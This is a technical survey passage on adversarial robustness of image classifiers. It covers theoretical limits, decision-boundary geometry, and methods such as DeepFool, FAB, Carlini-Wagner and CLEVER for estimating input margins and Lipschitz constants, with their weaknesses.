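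Another argument starts from the errors a classifier makes on clean data. Suppose the inputs of one class are lists of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, and a classifier mislabels 1% of them. Whatever the shape of the mislabelled region, at least half of all the inputs are within an L2 distance of 2.33 of it, and at least 99% are within 4.65, while two typical inputs are about 78 apart. In many dimensions, even a region with a small share of the probability can be close to almost all inputs, an effect called concentration of measure. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines optimal transport with this kind of geometry to derive explicit lower limits on error under attack.

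This is compatible with the existence theorem because the argument requires a mislabelled region, and the theorem's classifier makes no errors. A trained network does make errors, even if a perfect classifier exists. Whether the argument applies to it depends on how the images of a class are spread out. The pixel values of a photograph are far from independent, so the Gaussian figures do not carry over to images.

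### What robustness costs when the classes are separated

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data than finding an accurate one. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied classes that a linear classifier can separate with every example at least r from the boundary. For some of these distributions in d dimensions, the clean error of a standard margin-maximizing method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but the robust error of any method at budget r is at least proportional to d/n. A slightly tilted boundary can still label every example correctly, but it will pass within r of some of them, so the learner needs enough examples near the margin to find the right angle.

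The need for extra training examples disappears if the classes are farther apart than robustness requires. If a linear boundary separates the classes and lies at least r + γ from every example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a method whose robust error at budget r is at most proportional to 1/(γ²n) for data of a fixed overall extent, with no dependence on d. Distances between individual images do not show whether CIFAR-10 has such a boundary, even though half its class separation is 3.4 times the budget.

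A simple boundary may also be unable to use the full distance between the classes. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* with an example on a grid. In a simplified version, one class lies at the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), ... and the other at (0,1), (1,2), (2,3), .... The L-infinity class separation is 1, so a robust radius of 0.5 is possible. The best straight line between the two rows is only 0.25 from each point, while a staircase-shaped boundary reaches the full 0.5.

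In small experiments with two input features, Sanyal and colleagues found that ordinary training produced much simpler boundaries than robustness required, and that adversarial training produced more complex ones. They also tested more detailed labels on CIFAR-100. A network that learned the fine classes and then summed the scores within each broad class was more robust at every budget tested than one trained on the broad classes directly. They caution that a boundary can look more complicated without requiring a statistically more complex family of classifiers. In their grid example, a simple rule about odd and even coordinates produces the robust boundary.

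In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones took each CIFAR-10 training image and found the closest blend, or weighted average, of its 3,072 nearest neighbours from another class. The closest blend of all was at an L2 distance of 0.578 from its original image, while half the smallest distance between images of different classes was 1.375. They examined 132 blends that were closer than 1.375. To give such a blend the original image's label, a classifier has to bend its boundary in between the neighbours that were blended. In the four pairs of networks they report in detail, robust networks kept the original label on 79% to 94% of the blends, and networks of the same design with ordinary training kept it on 50% to 62%. This fits the idea that robust boundaries are more complex, though 132 unusual images are too few to support a firm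 claim about the whole boundary.

Most of these blends were strongly blurred pictures with no recognisable object. Kienitz and colleagues therefore argue that half the class separation overstates how far a label should reach. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 is still below 0.578. A perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has an L2 length of 1.74, well above 0.578, but an attacker with that budget may still be unable to reach any of the blends.

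Robust training can also lose accuracy by failing to fit unusual examples. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An ordinary network usually learns these wrong labels, and each one can create a small region of the wrong class among correctly labelled images. When they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted all the training labels. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 belonged to randomly relabelled images. Adversarial training helps when it ignores wrong labels, but a rare, correctly labelled image can look like a labelling error. Sanyal and colleagues show cases where an adversarially trained network misclassified an unusual training image and a very similar test image, while an ordinary network got both right. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training at an L2 budget of 1.0 lowered clean accuracy from 95.25%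 to 81.62% on test images and from 99.98% to 86.03% on training images. Some of the observed tradeoff between robustness and accuracy may therefore come from rare examples, even if the classes never overlap.

### How far a robust boundary moves when the classes overlap

If the classes do overlap, the most accurate classifier gives each input its most probable label. This is the Bayes classifier, and its boundary lies where two classes are equally probable. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far the boundary moves when the classifier instead minimizes error under attack, for two classes and a classifier of any shape. Within any bounded part of the input space, the Hausdorff distance (the worst mismatch) between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most proportional to √ε if the Bayes boundary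 may have corners, and to ε if it is smooth.

A rough calculation in two dimensions explains these rates. An attack with a small budget ε increases the error by about ε times the length of the boundary, because it turns inputs close to the boundary into errors. Cutting off a corner to a depth h shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which reduces the error added by the attack by about εh. The cut also mislabels an area proportional to h², where the two class probabilities differ by an amount proportional to h, so it adds about h³ to the clean error. These two changes balance when h is proportional to √ε. Moving a smoothly curved stretch of boundary by h also reduces the error added by the attack by about εh, but it adds about h² to the clean error, so the changes balance when h is proportional to ε.

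Morris and colleagues find that robustness in this setting makes the boundary shorter and smoother than the best possible one. Sanyal and colleagues find that robust boundaries are more complex, but they compare them with the simple boundary that ordinary training finds. Morris and colleagues also point to earlier work by Preetum Nakkiran, who suggested that robustness conflicts with simplicity more than with accuracy.

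Their theorem does not apply to r-separated data, because it requires that an input of at least one class can occur at every point and that one class becomes steadily more probable farther from the boundary. The theorem gives only a distance, so the loss of accuracy also depends on how many inputs lie in the strip that changes label. The multiplying constant is unknown for real images and typically grows with the number of dimensions, d. For a finite training set, the proof needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. Fewer examples might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

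### Whether people still recognise the perturbed images

All these arguments rest on the assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Their best network, which led the RobustBench table, misclassified 2,629 test images under AutoAttack. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions of these images.

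Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. In a separate analysis, Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs that network accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, no matter how much computation was used for training.

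The human figure is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and they worked with pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. They also made mistakes on the unperturbed versions of these images, so the attack does not account for every error, although their accuracy was about 25% lower on the perturbed ones. However, the attack targeted a network, and one designed to mislead people might make more than 727 images unrecognisable within the same perturbation budget.

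If even some of these judgements are right, the distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 images overstates how much change a classifier should tolerate. Half that distance is 0.106, but people no longer see the original class in some pictures after a change of only 0.031. A classifier that kept its label for every change up to 0.106 would be stable at those pictures but wrong by human judgement. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still misclassifies about a fifth of the remaining images.

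## Measuring the distance from an input to the boundary

For a linear classifier, one division gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a deep network, finding this distance means searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes as a non-convex, NP-hard problem. Every known exact method can therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Exact solvers exist for ReLU networks, but they do not scale to the large networks in common use.

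Researchers therefore bound the input margin from both sides. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the boundary cannot be farther away than the adversarial example it finds. A proof, such as the one behind m/2L, gives a lower bound. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) note that proofs are substantially harder to obtain in practice, while a weak attack may give an upper bound too high to be useful.

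*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) shows how searching a grid of inputs can narrow the gap between the bounds. If half the size of a grid cell is no larger than the guaranteed radius at every grid point, the search cannot miss an adversarial example between the points, and the smallest adversarial distance on the grid exceeds the true one by at most half a cell. The obstacle is the number of points. A full grid with only two values for each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 points, a 925-digit number.

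### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimate the distance by applying the linear formula repeatedly. Starting from an input that the network assigns to class c, their algorithm works as follows:

1. For every rival class j, compute the score gap f_c − f_j at the current point, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Treat each gap as linear, so that the distance to each rival's boundary is the gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
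3. Choose the rival with the smallest distance and move to the nearest point on its linearised boundary. In L2 this move follows the gradient of the gap. In L-infinity it changes every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign.
4. If the label has not changed, go back to step 1 from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of the moves, lengthened by 2% so that it ends just across the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that about three rounds are usually enough.

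DeepFool was much faster than the penalty method that Szegedy and colleagues had used. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.3% of the image's own length, and each took about a second to compute. The penalty method's perturbations averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image. The fast gradient sign method's averaged 12%, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because that method is designed for L-infinity and the perturbations were measured in L2.

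Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It can greatly overestimate the distance even when the input is a single number. With the score gap tanh(x), the input at x = 2 and the boundary at 0, the slope at the input is so small that the linearised boundary is 13.6 away. DeepFool's first move therefore lands at −11.6, where the label has changed, so the algorithm stops. It returns a distance of about 13.9, but the true distance is 2.

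When an input has several values, DeepFool can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose the input is at (0, 0) and the first move leads to (1, 0), where the label is unchanged. The new linearised boundary is the line 0.6x + 0.8y = 1.1. DeepFool moves to the point on this line nearest to (1, 0), which is (1.3, 0.4), at a distance of 1.36 from the original input. But the point on the line nearest to the original input is (0.66, 0.88), at a distance of 1.10. This happens because DeepFool minimises the length of each move from the current point, without minimising the total distance from the original input.

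### Penalty methods and FAB

Carlini and Wagner make the total length part of what the attack minimises. For a chosen target class, they look for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · h(x + δ),

where h is the amount by which the highest other score exceeds the target's score, or zero once the target leads. If the constant c is too small, the attack leaves the label unchanged. If c is too large, the search rushes across the boundary and pays little attention to distance. A binary search therefore looks for the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value tried. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w instead. Several random starting points reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. Repeating the attack for every target class and keeping the shortest perturbation gives an estimate of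 the input margin.

The choice of h can substantially change the measured distance. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions on 1,000 MNIST images. The average L2 distance to the easiest target class was 1.94 with the version above and 2.46 with cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used. Using cross-entropy would therefore have made the same network's margin appear 27% larger. Losses computed after the softmax are a problem because they can be almost flat around a confidently classified image and steep near the boundary. For one such loss, the average gradient was about 2^−20 at the original image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits the whole path.

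FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, keeps DeepFool's linear steps and corrects their drift. At every step, Croce and Hein find two points on the linearised boundary: the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original input. The attack moves to a weighted average of the two. In the example above, these points are (1.3, 0.4) and (0.66, 0.88). The weight on the second is the current point's distance from the line divided by the sum of both distances, 0.5/(0.5 + 1.1) = 0.31, unless this exceeds a preset cap. Without a cap, FAB would move to (1.1, 0.55), which is 1.23 from the original input instead of DeepFool's 1.36. (The attack also takes a slightly longer step than this, to help it cross the boundary.)

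DeepFool stops when the label changes, whereas FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original input and starts again, so it can follow the boundary to closer and closer points. FAB ends with a short search along the line from the best adversarial example to the original input. This removes any remaining overshoot and would fix the tanh example.

A single run of FAB gives a distance for every input, and so an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD tests one budget at a time. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's result, but with the usual cross-entropy loss it can make PGD's gradients vanish, and the failed search can then look like a large margin.

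### How large the errors are

The table gives the average L2 distances that Brau and colleagues obtained by running several estimators on the same networks. DDN searches on a sphere around the input, shrinking the sphere when it finds an adversarial example and enlarging it when it doesn't. The penalty search resembles Carlini and Wagner's attack. The last column shows their own method, which follows a straight line from the input.

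| Dataset | DeepFool | DDN | Penalty search | Shortest of these three | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.526 | 1.287 | 1.198 | 1.172 | 1.467 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.318 | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.346 | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.283 | 0.483 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1.516 | 1.343 | 1.262 | 1.204 | 1.667 |

DeepFool's average is 22% to 30% above the shortest distance found. The real error may be larger, because the shortest distance found is also only an upper bound on the true distance. The comparison leaves out images whose shortest distance was above 2.0 on MNIST and GTSRB or above 0.5 on the other two. Greater accuracy took more computation. The penalty search needed 30,000 to 51,000 network evaluations, compared with 1,000 for DDN and two or three per class for DeepFool.

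The straight-line method is the least accurate on three of the four datasets, but it comes with a bound on its own error. For each rival class, it computes the gradient of the score gap once, at the input, and follows that direction until the gap first reaches zero. Finding this point is a root-finding problem in one variable, which repeated halving of an interval solves cheaply. Let t be the smallest such distance over all rivals, and d the true distance. Since the line ends on the boundary, d cannot exceed t. Brau and colleagues prove that, for inputs close enough to the boundary,

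t/1.461 < d ≤ t.

The proof works because the gradient changes little between such an input and the boundary, and the boundary itself is nearly flat at that scale. If the gradient of the gap has a length of at least s near the boundary and changes by at most K per unit of distance, the inequality holds for inputs within about 0.135 × s/K of the boundary. The estimate is therefore reliable at greater distances when the boundary bends gently.

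Nobody knows s and K for a large network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the width of the zone from a sample of test images. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 was 0.13. Because the width is estimated, the lower bound t/1.461 is no longer guaranteed. It failed for 0.12% to 0.54% of the images inside the zone, depending on the dataset, meaning that it was not below the shortest distance found. The theorem also assumes scores with continuous derivatives of every order, which ReLU networks do not have.

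### How the distance changes during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool after each pass through the training data to measure the average L2 and L-infinity distances to the decision boundary for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

Under ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance from an image to the boundary was very small at the start, jumped after the first pass, and then declined over the remaining 39 passes. Training and test images had similar distances throughout. Overfitting probably does not explain the decline, because the distances shrank even while the test error was still falling.

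In a second run, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half the images in every training batch with adversarial examples from PGD. The average distance on Fashion-MNIST declined only slightly and stayed relatively high. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average L2 distance was nearly twice that of the ordinarily trained network. This is the only ratio they state as a number; they present the rest as graphs. They report the same decline under ordinary training for CIFAR-10 but leave those results to a later version.

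Misclassified images were on average much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards them. When the boundary passes a misclassified image, that image becomes correctly classified with almost no margin, which lowers the average margin of correctly classified images too.

All these distances are upper bounds computed with DeepFool. If DeepFool overestimates more for one network than for another, part of the measured difference between them comes from the attack. Mickisch and colleagues call for checks with stronger attacks and formal verification. The direction of the adversarial training result agrees with much other evidence, but the finding that distances decline during ordinary training depends more heavily on DeepFool.

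### Random directions and the worst direction

The linear case shows why random noise is much weaker than an attack. If the score gap is linear with weights w and equals m at the input, the distance to the boundary along a unit vector v is m/|w·v|. An attacker chooses v parallel to w, which gives a distance of m/‖w‖. A random direction in D dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, with |w·v| typically about ‖w‖/√D, so the boundary is about √D times as far away as it is in the attacker's direction.

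For a CIFAR-10 image, √D is about 55. The linear classifier with weights of ±0.01 had its boundary at an L2 distance of 1.80, so the boundary is about 100 away along a typical random direction. But valid CIFAR-10 images are at most 55.4 apart, the distance from all black to all white. An image moved in most random directions would therefore leave the range of valid pixel values long before it reached the boundary.

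An attacker who can combine S random directions can usually reach the boundary with a smaller perturbation than one limited to a single random direction. Projecting the weight vector onto the space these directions span multiplies its length by about √(S/D), where D is the input dimension, so the boundary is about √(D/S) times as far away as in the worst direction. With 48 random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, it would be about 8 times as far away.

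Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested in which directions the boundary is close to an input. They trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the classes differed along one direction and the other 99 dimensions contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.50 along the informative direction, 27.90 within one random three-dimensional subspace, and 102.0 within a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the informative direction. If the boundary were flat, the distance within a typical random three-dimensional subspace would be about 14. The measured 27.90 may be larger because this particular subspace was less aligned with the informative direction than average, or because the network's boundary is not flat.

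Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative for real images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the image space by frequency. They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, with broad shapes at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. They then used a restricted version of DeepFool to find the nearest boundary within one band of frequencies at a time. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer at low frequencies than at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

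Two experiments indicate that the data cause this pattern. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every MNIST and ImageNet image and trained new networks, the pattern of distances swapped too, though not as an exact mirror image. They also removed the higher frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had a much more distant boundary at high frequencies, yet its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3%. A network trained on the original images labelled only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, which suggests that it had come to depend on fine detail it largely didn't need.

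They conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help to separate the training classes. The experiments support a strong tendency of this kind, but "only" slightly overstates it, since the measured distances in uninformative directions were large but finite.

Adversarial training increased the distances most at high frequencies, even though the CIFAR-10 network's training perturbations were concentrated at low ones. Small changes to the training images can evidently move the boundary a long way in directions perpendicular to those changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions and briefly continued training. The boundary moved far from those 100 images along the original attack directions but changed much less around 1,000 other images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

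Measuring a margin along only some directions can also change what it predicts. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that on most of their tasks the average input margin poorly predicted which networks would have the highest clean test accuracy. It predicted this well when they measured it only along the three to eight directions in which the training data varied most. But a restricted margin can never be smaller than the full one, and an attacker can use any direction, so a large restricted margin is not evidence of robustness.

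### What a mean distance hides

Many of these results are averages, and an average distance can rank two networks in the wrong order for a given budget. Suppose two networks classify the same ten images correctly, with these L2 distances to the boundary:

- Network A: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1, 2.4, 2.7
- Network B: 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9

| | Mean distance | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 |
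|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.10 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Network B | 0.73 | 100% | 90% | 0% |

Network A has the larger mean distance, but an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 can fool it on half the images, compared with only one image for network B. Increasing the distance for network A's last image from 2.7 to 10 would raise the network's mean distance to 1.83 without changing any of its robust accuracies in the table.

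If misclassified inputs count as distance zero, the mean distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. It therefore weights budgets large enough to make the picture unrecognisable as heavily as the small ones that matter in practice. Mickisch and colleagues instead include misclassified images in their averages at their actual distance from the boundary, although these images contribute nothing to robust accuracy. DeepFool's original robustness score divides each distance by the image's norm before averaging, so the same absolute distance counts for more in a dark picture than in a bright one.

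Reporting the full curve, or at least its value at a stated budget, avoids these problems. The result is still affected by the attack's error, which matters most when many images have margins just below the budget.

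## Measuring local smoothness and the shape of the boundary

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin. A lower bound of the form m/L needs an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which is also hard to find. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) recounts that computing the constant is NP-hard and that, under a standard complexity conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably approximate it. Researchers therefore estimate it by sampling or searching, or compute it for small networks. Others measure how sharply the boundary bends, or how gradually the network's confidence changes across it.

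### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues, who extended the margin-Lipschitz bound to ReLU networks, turned it into a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). For an input x of predicted class c and a rival class j, CLEVER estimates L_j, the steepest slope of the score gap f_c − f_j in a ball of radius R around x:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball and compute the dual norm of the gap's gradient at each.
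2. Keep the largest of these norms.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point, a, as the estimate of L_j.
5. Report the smaller of R and (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/a.

This is the score for one rival. The untargeted score is the smallest score over all rivals.

The fit in step 4 extrapolates beyond the steepest slope that the sampling found. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent draws can follow only three families of distribution in the limit. The slopes in a ball have a finite maximum, so the fit uses the reverse Weibull family, the only one of the three with a finite upper end-point. The cumulative distribution is exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y below a, where a is the end-point, b sets the width and k sets the shape.

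A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the Weibull distribution for at least 93% of the images on every network. But the test mostly checks values that the sampling reached, and the end-point lies beyond them. Weng and colleagues also prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm can take only finitely many values. In that case, the maximum of a large enough sample equals the largest of these values, and the limit theorem does not justify a Weibull fit. The fit may still be a useful approximation, but this has to be tested empirically.

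Another weakness of uniform sampling is that, in high dimensions, almost all the samples lie near the surface of the ball. The experiments used R = 5, and for a CIFAR-10 image in L2, the chance that a random point in this ball lies within 4.9 of the centre is 0.98^3,072, or about 10^−27. Yet attacks on one of the CIFAR-10 networks succeeded at an average distance of about 0.2. If the scores change faster near the input than among these distant, noisy images, uniform sampling will not detect this.

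Sampling gradients is still much better than the older method of sampling pairs of points and measuring the slope between them. The line between two random points has a random direction, so for a CIFAR-10 image the slope along it is typically only about 1/55 of the steepest slope. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the older method gave an average L2 score of 2.50 for random target classes, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded at 0.37.

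### How CLEVER scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attack distances on eleven networks, using 500 test images for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and 100 for each ImageNet network. The table gives average L2 values for seven of the networks. "Attack" means Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the runner-up is the class with the second-highest score, which is usually the easiest target.

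| Network | Random target: attack | Random target: CLEVER | Runner-up: attack | Runner-up: CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, convolutional, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
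| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

Most of the scores are below the attack distances, as lower bounds should be. Three are above them, which means the attack found adversarial examples inside the radius that CLEVER estimates to be safe. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the CLEVER score for the runner-up class is more than twice the attack distance. The attack needed a much smaller perturbation to reach the runner-up class than a random class, but the CLEVER score hardly changed.

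Averages also hide failures on individual images. The L2 score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of the images on Inception-v3, depending on the target, but for at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small.

The bounded ReLU network shows how the CLEVER score can mislead someone comparing defences. This defence caps the output of every unit. On MNIST it doubled the score for random targets, to 2.565, and Weng and colleagues took such increases as a sign of greater resilience. However, the average attack distance fell slightly, from 2.005 to 1.923. Attack distances are only upper bounds on the margin, so this does not prove that the defence weakened the network. But the score must overestimate the average margin towards the target, which cannot exceed the average attack distance.

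The CLEVER scores in L-infinity were far below the attack distances. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method needed an average perturbation of 0.018 to reach any other class, while the CLEVER score was 0.002. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may mean a stronger attack exists. It may equally mean that m/L is a loose bound for this network.

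CLEVER is also slow to compute. On one graphics card of the time, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call CLEVER's lower-bound estimate "often incorrect" and propose a score that is faster to compute. They divide the predicted class's lead by the rate at which an attack's steps would close it, using slopes at the original input. This avoids CLEVER's large sample but assumes that the slope stays constant up to the boundary, which fails badly in the tanh example.

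### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs a case in which CLEVER fails completely. It puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network, rounding every input value to one of, say, 255 levels. The rounding barely affects what the network computes, but a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point. CLEVER therefore gives the highest possible score, R, as if the network were constant.

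CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps lacks, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose the ramps are so narrow that each of 3,072 input values has a 10^−10 probability of landing on one. In about 85% of runs, none of CLEVER's 512,000 samples would touch a ramp, and the score would be 5. But the slope on a ramp is ten billion times what it would be without the staircase, so the true Lipschitz constant guarantees almost no robustness.

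This can happen even if nobody deliberately builds a staircase function. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so every computed function is either constant or changes in small jumps. Some units also saturate, meaning their output becomes so flat that the computer rounds its slope to zero. Goodfellow's main worry is that someone who obtains a high CLEVER score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

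Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. It uses the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, and its many random samples are likely to reach beyond a small region where gradients are masked. If a network contains a known step without useful gradients, they use a smooth substitute, as adaptive attackers do, and calculate the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged.

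They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two input transformations that mask gradients. One rounds each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applies JPEG compression. For runner-up targets, the average L2 CLEVER score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG. Across all the target types they tried, the transformations lowered the score by 19% to 28%, so CLEVER did not falsely indicate that either one improved robustness.

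The reply addresses masking that the evaluator knows about, and Goodfellow had already said that such an evaluator might get reasonable estimates by removing the staircase. It protects much less against masking that nobody has noticed. The substitute gradient is also the gradient of a different function from the deployed network, so the theorem behind CLEVER no longer connects the score to that network's margin.

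### Why an estimate of a lower bound is not a bound

Goodfellow's more general point is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A lower bound on the distance to the boundary requires an upper bound on the slope, but sampling gives only a lower bound on the maximum slope, because some slope in the ball may be steeper than any sampled. Dividing the logit margin by the largest sampled slope therefore gives a radius at least as large as the one the theorem guarantees, and possibly much larger.

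The Weibull fit corrects for this by raising the slope estimate, but it can raise it too little or too much, so the resulting score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the margin. If the CLEVER score is 0.3, there could still be an adversarial example at distance 0.1, or the true margin could be 1. An attack distance is always a valid upper bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes CLEVER as scalable and often tight, but without a formal certificate.

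Choosing the larger of two estimates can make the problem worse. Weng, Zhang and colleagues also built a second-order CLEVER, which samples the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value and uses the extrapolated maximum in the second-order bound. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, its average score was 0.026 for runner-up targets, compared with 0.024 for the first-order version, and 0.036 for random targets, compared with 0.049. Choosing the larger radius is safe when both are proved, but when both are estimated, it tends to select the one that is more overestimated.

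### Searching for the steepest slope

Gradient ascent can look for steep slopes directly instead of relying on random samples. For an input x, it tries to find the point x′ in the ball that maximises

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖,

where f is the whole list of scores. The search starts at a random x′, repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the ratio, and brings it back whenever it leaves the ball. The largest ratio found is the empirical local Lipschitz constant at x, and an average over many inputs gives one number for the network.

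Every ratio is a slope between two actual inputs, so any error makes the estimate too low and the robustness computed from it too high. In the earlier example with a logit margin of 4 and L = 10, the guaranteed radius was 0.2. If the search finds a slope of only 5, the same formula gives 0.4. The search also keeps one of the two points fixed at x, so it estimates the anchored constant, which can be smaller than the full local one. Gradient masking can defeat this method as it can defeat PGD. On a staircase, the scores have zero gradient at practically every point, so the gradient doesn't show which direction changes them fastest, and the search can raise the ratio only by moving x′ towards x.

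The result also depends on whether f is the logits or the softmax probabilities. In the linear two-class example with a score gap of 1, multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten leaves the boundary in place but pushes the probability of the true label so close to 1 that its slope at the input becomes about 430 times smaller. At the boundary, the same slope becomes ten times larger. Measured with probabilities, the rescaled network can therefore look far smoother or far steeper than the original, depending on whether the ball reaches the boundary. Dividing the logit margin by the logit slope cancels the rescaling.

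A steep change shared by all the scores also raises the ratio, even though it doesn't affect the prediction. Searching for the steepest slope of each score gap avoids this problem but requires a separate search for every rival class.

### Exact constants and certified upper limits

The local Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly for small networks. A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear, so its constant is the largest slope of any piece. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends an earlier algorithm of this kind from ReLU networks to all networks built from continuous, piecewise linear parts, and lets the user choose any Lp norm.

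The algorithm first calculates an upper limit on the slope anywhere in the ball or other region of interest. It then splits the region into smaller ones, calculates an upper limit for each, and discards those whose limit is below a slope already found elsewhere. It always splits the region with the highest remaining limit next. Splittgerber uses the slopes at a few random points for the initial lower limit. CLEVER samples the same quantities, but here they show only that the constant is at least that large. A user who stops the algorithm early still has valid lower and upper limits.

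A layer of d ReLU units can have up to 2^d combinations of active and inactive units, so the running time is exponential in the worst case. Splittgerber recommends the method for testing faster estimators and for small models that work with sensitive data.

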